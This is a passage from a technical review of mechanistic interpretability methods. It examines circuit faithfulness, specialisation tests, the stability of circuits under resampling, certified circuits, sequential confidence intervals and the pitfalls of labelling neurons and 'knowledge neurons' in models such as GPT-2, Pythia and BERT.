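These prompts came from the ordinary templates and were not written to be difficult, yet the worst case for the IOI circuit was more than five standard deviations above its mean. Many of its worst cases involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace), and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. Reading a pattern off the ten worst cases in a million is itself a form of selection, so the pattern needs separate evidence, some of which they provide in an appendix. The prompts used only eight objects, so other objects could produce worse cases.

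The Docstring circuit, by contrast, often failed because the replacement values leaked an answer into it. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same counterfactual prompt, which contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word did not appear in the original prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did best, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

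The test is stricter than the usual one in two ways. The IOI counterfactuals could differ from the original in the object and the place as well as the names, whereas the standard pairs differ only in the names. KL divergence also counts every difference in the predicted distribution, including differences on words that are not names, so a high value does not mean that the circuit chose "John".

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples are needed. To obtain a figure that is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability, a researcher can draw 1,049 independent pairs and take the 99.5th percentile of the sample. A similar guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 pairs. Their own million combinations reuse the same prompts, so they cautiously count them as 1,000. Random sampling cannot bound the maximum in this way, because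 a failure that affects one prompt in a million will usually be missed.

### Comparing the damage across tasks

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still be a general mechanism that the model uses for many tasks. Other tasks are needed for comparison to show that it is specialised. One approach is to ablate the heads and check that performance drops more on the target task than on the control tasks.

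Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, defines a head's selectivity as:

selectivity = damage to the target task − largest damage to any control task

Damage is the drop in the log-probability of the right answer when the head's output is set to zero. Subtracting the largest damage on any control task, rather than the average, keeps several unaffected tasks from masking a badly damaged one.

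Quirke tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, times and factual recall, 18 combinations of model and task in all. In 13 of them, a set of five heads was clearly selective. In two more, ablating the heads damaged other tasks as well as the target, and in the remaining three the heads failed the test. For calculations with clock times in Qwen2.5 7B, ablating the five best heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 (dividing its probability by about 6.5), compared with 0.486 (a factor of about 1.6) for the worst-affected control task. When heads are chosen by their selectivity, that score, like any other, should be measured again on prompts that weren't used to choose them.

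The heads might still do something less specific than "add times". To test this, Quirke copied their activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the heads carried the instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the sum. The log-probability of the other prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the copied activations came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, so the heads were apparently carrying general context. Quirke ran the full version of this test on about eight combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer of an operation in any.

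The failure to transfer an operation is weaker evidence than a success would have been, because Quirke's method can miss transferable states. It recovered some known ones when the receiving prompt left the task open. But when the prompt specified a competing operation, as in the main tests, it worked in only one of three small models trained for the purpose.

Control tasks also have to be similar enough to the target task that the same heads might handle both. Heads that add times will look highly specialised if the control task is factual recall, even if they do all kinds of arithmetic.

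### Running one task's circuit on another

The other approach is to run the same circuit on a different task. A specialised circuit should be faithful on its own task and poor on others. Researchers often report this result alongside the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical circuits.

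*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found that circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for linguistic tasks and were not faithful on those tasks. Both results are what we would expect if the circuits were specialised, and the pattern was generally stable across five models.

Edge overlap and cross-task performance can also disagree. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared tasks about the rules of a language with tasks about using it. It found no consistent set of edges shared across the circuits for the rule-based tasks, but these circuits performed one another's tasks better than the circuits for language use did. Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same job because several routes may connect the same components.

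Transfer in only one direction calls for a different conclusion. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in a missing amino acid in a protein sequence. The circuit for segments that repeat with small changes also worked on exact repeats, and was more faithful there than the circuits found for exact repeats. The circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on altered ones. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the model has one core mechanism and adds to it for the harder case. However, the more general circuit was also larger, with about 17% of the components compared with 14%, and size alone should give it some advantage in transfer.

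### Seventy-five circuits that looked specialised

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is the most thorough test of whether circuits that look different do different things. In its copying task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then predict the target. The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

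They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text. Words in the rarest band occur about 1 to 4 times per million tokens, and those in the most common band about 54 to 186 times. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same distribution of word lengths across bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to their natural frequency. The researchers generated three independent datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. They set ACDC's threshold on validation prompts from the mixed condition and used separate test prompts for the results.

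Several results suggested specialisation. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The edges common to all five conditions made up 65.5% of an average circuit in the smallest model but only 15.4% in the largest. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. A researcher with only these results could have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

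| Pythia model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The last two columns are evidence against specialisation. Circuits did almost as well on words from other conditions as on words from their own. The differences in overlap are statistically reliable but amount to only 8 to 55 edges in circuits of roughly 400 to 3,600 edges. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialisation".

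The averages hide one asymmetry in the 1.4B model. Circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words, about 11 points below the rare-word circuits' own score. The researchers attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the others. This one-way pattern, also seen in the protein models, suggests that ACDC prunes too much when the words are easy, not that rare words have their own mechanism.

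In a more direct test that did not involve circuits, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

### What the circuits share

The researchers then tested the edges that different conditions had in common. On their own, the edges found in all five conditions recovered less of the full circuit's accuracy as the models grew: 71% in the 70M model, 67% in 160M, 53% in 410M, 45% in 1B and only 14% in 1.4B. But requiring an edge to appear in every condition is very strict when several edges can perform the same function. Keeping the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M.

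They also added each condition's other edges back to the strict core. In the 1.4B model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Transfer was lowest in the 70M model, at 81%. Adding random edges raised accuracy by at most 3 points.

These percentages are weaker evidence of specialisation than they seem. The study describes the added edges as specific to one condition, but the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added set seems to include every edge outside the strict core. Many of those edges belong to two, three or four conditions, and a shared edge can be expected to help every condition that shares it. The comparison of whole circuits in the table does not have this problem.

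### Scoring edges or whole components

The strict core's poor result in the 1.4B model depends on how the test treats edges, so it would have been easy to miss. In edge-level scoring, only the edges in the circuit carry their normal values. In source-level scoring, a component with at least one edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those that the search discarded. If a head has edges to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges, source-level scoring also restores the other 49.

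The strict core of the 1.4B model was about 12% accurate under edge-level scoring and about 97% accurate under source-level scoring, a difference of 85 points. The difference was 22 points in the 70M model. A researcher using only source-level scoring would have concluded that the core was nearly a complete circuit.

The 85 points apply to this deliberately reduced core. The complete 1.4B circuits already scored 88% with edge-level scoring, so they had little room to improve. Miller and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit also showed that the more permissive test doesn't always give the higher score. The two methods measure different things, and a claim about particular connections needs edge-level scoring.

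### Could the tests have found a difference?

Finding no specialisation means little if the tests could not have detected it. The researchers therefore built a case in which they knew the answer, training ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of word pairs memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the later attention heads destroyed the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the later MLP layers did the reverse.

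The same procedure found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. They were 58% accurate on the other rule, compared with 50% for choosing at random between the two rules' answers. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

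This control shows that the tests can detect when two rules use almost entirely separate components. Partial specialisation would be harder to find, so the researchers calculated the smallest advantage on a circuit's own condition that the test had an 80% chance of detecting. It was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they share datasets and circuits, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

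The added edges did show an advantage of about this size. They helped their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, a statistically significant difference in all five models. The researchers attribute it to the ablation method, because it vanished when they replaced activations with zeros. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left almost nothing to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger (5 to 7 points) but too variable to be significant. The evidence rules out the large specialisation that the edge overlaps seemed to suggest, but a small one remains possible.

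The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The advantage on a circuit's own band was between 0.2 and 1.9 points, and it remained significant only for the 410M model after correction for multiple tests. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models, which is consistent with circuit size having caused it.

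The one clear effect of word frequency on copying was that the models settled on rare words later, about 78% to 90% of the way through their layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The same circuit can therefore reach an answer at a later layer on some inputs than on others. Because ACDC ignores token positions, two frequency bands that used the same edge at different positions would appear to share it. The researchers checked the importance scores and found only slight positional differences, but they did not repeat the transfer tests with circuits that specify positions.

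## How far the result depends on the sample and the method

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, pairs of circuits found in the largest Pythia model had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, even when their prompts used words from the same frequency band. A researcher who runs the search only once will not see this variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a circuit is an estimate that could have come out differently with another sample or method, so they want researchers to report how much it varies.

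### From single prompts to a circuit

Methods such as EAP choose edges in three steps:

1. Score every edge on each pair of clean and counterfactual prompts.
2. Average each edge's scores, to estimate its average effect over all prompts of that kind.
3. Keep the edges whose averages pass a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest.

To measure the variation in the first step, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, for IOI and Greater-Than. The measured effects contain no approximation error, but their standard deviation across prompts was often about half their mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the measured effects, and their spread was smaller too, but not by as much.

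Variation between prompts is not necessarily error, since an edge may really matter more for some sentences than for others. Averaging also removes much of the variation. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. An edge that scores twice the threshold is almost certain to be kept in both cases. But if an edge's true average is only 5% above the threshold and the errors are normally distributed, the search will miss it in 17% of samples in the first case and 32% in the second. Small differences in score can therefore determine whether the third step includes an edge, so a circuit with many edges near the threshold will be unstable even if its averages are fairly precise.

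### Reading an overlap score

If two circuits have ten edges each and share eight, there are 12 different edges in total, so the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. For circuits of equal size, the share of edges in common is:

shared edges = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard index of 0.8 means that two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges, and an index of 0.33 means they share half. A difference in size also lowers the index. If a circuit of 20 edges contains every edge of a circuit of five, the index is only 0.25.

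### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this overlap for circuits that EAP-IG found in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. Their main test was the bootstrap, which simulates drawing a new sample when only one is available. They drew prompts at random from the original dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset was as large as the original. Some prompts appeared several times, and about 37% of the original prompts did not appear at all. They repeated the whole search on 100 such datasets and compared every pair of circuits. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts.

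| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The paraphrasing average leaves out subject-verb agreement. For the five model-task combinations with results in all three tests, the average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the gap is even wider.

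Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them did, which is odd because a bootstrap should give about the same overlap as fresh datasets of the same size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise, but something else probably differed between the tests, such as the amount of data. The error rates are further evidence of such a difference. On IOI, circuits from the ordinary Llama model disagreed with it on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test and 15% in the test with new datasets. The bootstrap result is good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but the comparison with paraphrasing is harder to trust.

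Bootstrap overlap also varied widely around the average. It was 0.33 for the instruction-trained Llama on Greater-Than, 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI and 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement would pass. That result is puzzling, because the reported KL divergence between the circuit and the model is exactly zero, yet the two give different answers on 8% of prompts.

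### New settings

Even when the prompts are fixed, the result can still depend on the researcher's choice of scoring method, way of combining scores and replacement value. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of these settings on the instruction-trained Llama and compared each circuit with a median one. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. Subject-verb agreement was much less sensitive to the settings, with no overlap below 0.53.

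The lowest figures come from very small circuits. The sizes imply that the two Greater-Than circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared three, and that the two IOI circuits, with nine and six, shared one. The model has 386,713 edges, so even this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the model on about 69% of prompts, so the result is better evidence about poor circuits than about good ones. On Greater-Than, where the error was about 20%, the two circuits differed both in how they combined scores and in what replaced the ablated activations. Miller and colleagues showed that a different replacement value can change what the circuit has to do, so the two circuits were likely to differ in at least some edges.

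Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals by adding random noise to GPT-2 small's embeddings. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude of the noise, and their overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2.

A larger experiment had more encouraging results. Across 330 Greater-Than circuits found in GPT-2 small with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The edge from MLP layer 10 to the output appeared in 92% of the circuits, while most of the 464 appeared in fewer than 30%. The searches therefore agreed on a small core of edges and chose the rest from a small part of the model. The Jaccard index cannot show this pattern because it gives every edge equal weight. It also cannot show whether two different circuits perform the same function, as the copying circuits did.

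### When several circuits fit equally well

More prompts would reduce the sampling error, but they might never narrow the candidates to a single explanation. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives satisfy the same criteria equally well, however much data there is. Méloux and colleagues stress that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since noise and approximation error can also cause instability.

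In an earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) removed both sources of error by using networks small enough to check completely. They trained the networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers listed every possible circuit and tested each one on its own. Many reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations.

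Different circuits can each reproduce a network's output perfectly, as in an invented network that computes XOR of two binary inputs with four hidden neurons. The first neuron detects that at least one input is 1, the second that both are, the third that only the first is, and the fourth that only the second is. The output is 1 if the sum of the first, third and fourth neurons, minus the second, is at least 1. The first two neurons compute XOR by themselves, and so do the last two. The pairs are the same size, so minimality is no reason to prefer either. In all, six of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons give the right answer on every input. Only the whole network would pass the completeness test, and both pairs would fail it because the network still works when either is removed.

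A circuit's interpretation can also be ambiguous. Suppose another circuit has two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 when A − B is above 0.2.

| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who counts A as "on" above 0.25 and B as "on" above 0.5 will conclude that A detects whether at least one input is 1 and B detects whether both are. Cut-offs of 0.75 for A and 0.05 for B reverse these roles. In both accounts the network computes XOR as "at least one, but not both", and both fit every activation in the table.

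An intervention can separate these two accounts. If the researcher sets A to 1 and leaves B at 0, the network outputs 1. This fits the first account, in which the new values mean "at least one, but not both", but not the second, which predicts 0. Tests of this kind, called interchange interventions, pair activation patching with the corresponding change in the proposed algorithm. They can rule out some explanations but don't always leave just one. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found that two different algorithms could both pass perfectly, and that one algorithm could match several different sets of neurons.

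It is hard to say how common such ties are in large language models, because nobody can list all their circuits. A large model has far more possible circuits, but it also has to give the right answer on far more inputs. How much the problem matters also depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable for predicting or controlling a model's behaviour, but that understanding how it works may require stricter criteria.

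### Guaranteeing stability when the prompts change

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to discard the unstable parts of a circuit and guarantee the rest. Their method works with any search:

1. Delete each discovery prompt with probability p and run the search on those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each edge enters the circuit.
3. Include the edge if there is strong statistical evidence that its inclusion rate is above a threshold τ. Otherwise leave it out, either as reliably absent or as undecided.

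The guarantee covers any r edits to the discovery prompts, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. Each run deletes all r edited prompts with probability pʳ, and it then gives the same circuit as it would have given without the edits. The edits can therefore change an edge's inclusion rate by at most 1 − pʳ. An edge that starts above τ will stay above one half as long as r is no larger than:

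r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For IOI in GPT-2 small, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.90, which gives r = 9. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, because the researchers estimate the inclusion rates from a finite number of runs.

According to the theorem, an edge's certified status does not change, but the proof shows only that a majority of runs would still include the edge. After nine edits, an inclusion rate of 91% could fall to 54%. That is still a majority, but it is below the 90% threshold, so the method would leave the edge out.

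One of the largest guarantees, for Greater-Than, covers 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The researchers obtained it by setting p to 0.99, so an average run used only one prompt. About 37% of runs would keep no prompts, so an edge could exceed the 95% threshold only if the empty runs also returned edges or were not counted. A large r therefore means mainly that most single prompts lead to the same edge, not that an ordinary 100-prompt search would return the same circuit after 59 changes.

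The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits without losing accuracy. On IOI, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges, while EAP-IG needed 30%. On Greater-Than, they needed 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for EAP-IG. They also scored higher on a longer version of IOI with added distractions (91% against 85%), but the full model scored only 79%, so higher accuracy there doesn't show that a circuit is more faithful to the model. Anani and colleagues reported the best result from nine settings for each test, while EAP-IG had no such settings, which may explain part of the difference.

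In image classifiers, certified circuits were more accurate than circuits chosen by a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, so the stricter threshold helped beyond the benefit of averaging. Repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973, which shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the result stable across seeds. Each repetition used the same images, so this doesn't show whether new images would give the same circuit. Because the scores for each image can be stored and reused, 1,000 runs took only 2.4 times as long as a single search in one test.

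None of this addresses non-identifiability. If every prompt has the same misleading regularity, the search may select the same wrong edges every time, and those edges will still be certified as stable. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the scoring method or the ablation.

### Testing while results arrive

Researchers often check their results during an experiment and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals do not account for this repeated checking. If a researcher checks at five evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one confidence interval misses the true value is about 14%, not 5%.

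Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces these intervals with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every prompt. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true average at once, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible sample sizes:

half-width after n prompts = √(log(2/δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6 · 0.05 / (π²n²)

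For scores between 0 and 1, an interval that allows repeated checking has a half-width of 0.070 after 2,000 prompts, more than double the 0.030 of a comparable interval that allows only a single check at the end.

A second version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method rejects a value if the gambler reaches that multiple by betting against it. The gambler wins faster when the scores vary little, so the intervals narrow faster. In Asiaee's IOI experiments, their half-width was about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts.

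Those experiments copied a circuit's clean activations into a counterfactual run and measured how much of the normal logit difference this recovered, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Asiaee asked how many prompts it took to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| IOI circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 | Prompts to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
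| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The three-head circuit contains only name movers, yet it receives almost the same certificate as the 13-head circuit. The certificate is correct, but restoring the name movers' clean outputs also restores the information they received from earlier heads. Asiaee acknowledges that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish whether the circuit is the right explanation.

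The result can depend more on which quantity is measured than on how precisely it is estimated. Asiaee limits each prompt's recovery to the range from 0 to 1, so recoveries of 0.5 and 1.5 average 0.75 instead of 1. This keeps extreme prompts from dominating the average, but it hides circuits that overshoot the full model. In a separate test on a small image classifier, a reduced version of the network agreed with the original 99% of the time when about a tenth of its units were swapped with those from another image, but only 69% of the time when half were swapped.

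The guarantee also assumes that the researcher fixes the measure, the kind of prompts and the kind of intervention in advance, so it does not remove the need to correct for multiple tests. Asiaee allows a researcher to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that the analysis gives those results less weight so that the average still describes the original population. In a small comparison, however, a sampler that learned from past failures needed more tests than random sampling, with a median of 3,800 against 1,217 to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, and 118 against 88 to show that fidelity was low.

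### What researchers should report

CircuitKIT includes a stability check in its evaluation (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*). It reports the Jaccard index between circuits from different samples and the rank correlation between their scores, which does not depend on a threshold. For six models and two tasks, average overlap was between 0.80 and 0.92, which seems to meet the standard that Méloux and colleagues propose.

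These circuits, however, kept about 70% of all heads and MLP layers. Two random sets of that size share 49% of the model's components and together cover 91%, so their expected Jaccard index is 0.54. The reported values are 57% to 82% of the way from this chance level to perfect agreement. For circuits with 20 edges out of hundreds of thousands, the chance level is practically zero. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore much easier for large circuits to meet, and researchers should also report the overlap of random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues also used only three samples per model and task, which they acknowledge limits statistical power.

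In their comparison of search methods, one method found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of faithfulness, although none of its 15 highest-ranked components was among the heads usually assigned to the IOI circuit. The faithfulness tests used about 70% of the model's components, which may well include the usual heads, so the circuit may not be an alternative mechanism. CircuitKIT offers an optional test that repeats the search and checks whether changing the model based on each new circuit has the same effect. This would show whether such differences matter in practice, but Seth and colleagues have not yet run it at scale.

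In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a wider system for checking studies. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that explained the same mechanism in conflicting ways. A third paper found both partly right but hard to compare because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results, and eventually turn what they learn into guidelines. They offer their own list of checks as high-level examples and warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality.

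The support for these and the other proposals varies.

| Proposed practice | Proposed by | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on new samples and report the overlap | Méloux and colleagues; Seth and colleagues | Evidence: bootstrap overlap ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 |
| Require an overlap above 0.8 over at least 100 samples | Méloux and colleagues | Convention |
| Use several kinds of counterfactual prompt | Lan and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues | Evidence: the choice changes both scores and circuits |
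| Test on held-out and counterfactual prompts | Lan and colleagues | Evidence: some circuits followed the wrong rule until new prompts exposed it |
| Run the method on null models | Lan and colleagues | Evidence: random networks can produce apparent findings |
| Use intervals that allow repeated checks | Asiaee | Mathematical proof, though the 95% level is a convention |

The evidence in the table shows that particular errors occur and that particular checks can catch them. The case for a formal audit system is less direct, because Lan and colleagues base it on precedents from other fields, such as minimum reporting requirements for gene-expression experiments, rather than on a comparison of audited and unaudited interpretability studies.

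## Testing claims about neurons

A transformer has far more neurons than heads, so testing them all without correction produces more false discoveries, about 1,800 in GPT-2 small. Each neuron's effect is also smaller, because an MLP layer adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons. Removing one neuron rarely changes an answer, even if that neuron contributes to it. Researchers therefore have to detect smaller effects while applying a stricter threshold.

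Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it can be unclear what an ablation has removed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-2 classified texts by emotion while researchers masked 20% of neurons, selected for one emotion. Accuracy fell by 91 percentage points on that emotion and by an average of 75 on the others. Masking only a certain range of each neuron's activations reduced these losses to 53 and 49 points but was no more selective. For a second emotion it was more selective, with losses of 48 and 33 points, compared with 88 and 74 when whole neurons were masked.

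### Labels from top-activating examples

Researchers usually label a neuron by running the model on a large collection of texts, reading the ten or so that activate the neuron most, and naming what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can go badly wrong. The paper's "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector for a special token that represents the whole sentence, not MLP neurons, but the labelling procedure is the same.

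The sentences that most activated neuron 221 supported a different label for it in each of three sources of text. In questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets.

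To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, looked as meaningful as the neurons. So when a neuron's top examples clearly share a concept, that is not evidence that the model uses the neuron for that concept. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

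Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Similar sentences get similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end of a direction differs between collections. Some patterns probably came from the annotators themselves, who reported averages of 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

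### Checking a label

One check on a neuron's label is to look at the whole range of the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron is labeled "songs" because nine of its top ten sentences are about songs, but only 100 of the 1,000 sentences that activate it are. The label then fits 90% of the top examples but only 10% of all the sentences that activate the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each collection into five groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. If the five frequencies were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend in a single collection, but only 1.9% did in all four. Chance would produce the same steady trend in four independent collections for only about one in 100 million pairs, so some neurons do track the same words across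 all four collections. The words with the most such trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", which seem more likely to reflect grammar or style than a topic like songs.

Another check is to predict the neuron's activation on unseen text from the label alone. That text should include sentences on which the neuron should not activate, because a label as broad as "text" would predict every high activation correctly. Researchers now use language models to write labels, but the developers of one such method say it "explains correlations, not mechanisms", as Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. When another group reassessed that method's labels, even the most confident ones had high error rates, and interventions based on them had little or no effect.

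### Knowledge neurons

The best-known dispute about neurons concerns whether a few of them store a fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied how BERT fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They selected neurons for each fact in three steps:

1. Write several prompts that express the fact, about nine on average.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt, and keep those that score above 20% of the highest score.
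3. Keep the neurons that pass on more than 70% of the prompts. Adjust this percentage until the facts of each type have between two and five neurons on average.

The score uses integrated gradients, the same idea as in EAP-IG, but varies a single neuron's activation instead of the prompt:

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its slope. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. An exact calculation would give P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is set to zero.

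The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts of different types shared 0.09. Dai and colleagues then set these neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and did the same to a similar number of the most active neurons. The table shows the average relative change in the probability of the right answer.

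| Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Most active neurons | −1.47% | −1.27% |

The comparison shows that strong activation alone does not explain the effect. But the result in the first column follows partly from how the neurons were selected, because the score had already picked out neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The effect of doubling is more independent evidence. Both changes are relative, so a 29% fall from a probability of 60% leaves 43%, and the answer may well remain the model's first choice.

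Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from each neuron's output vector and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice for 34.4% of facts, compared with 0% when they edited the same number of random neurons. This comparison is weak because random neurons may be inactive, and an inactive neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, whatever its output vector contains. The most active neurons would have been a fairer control here too.

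In a further test on web text, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on passages that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on passages chosen only because they mentioned the first. However, the test blanked out the answer in the first kind of passage and a random word in the second. A neuron that responds whenever a city name is missing could produce the same difference.

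### The objections to knowledge neurons

Niu and colleagues applied the same selection method to grammar, which nobody would call factual recall. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun, and found one BERT neuron for singular and one for plural. The method selected the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that".

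Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "two" and "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often describes plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that MLP layers store such patterns instead of knowledge.

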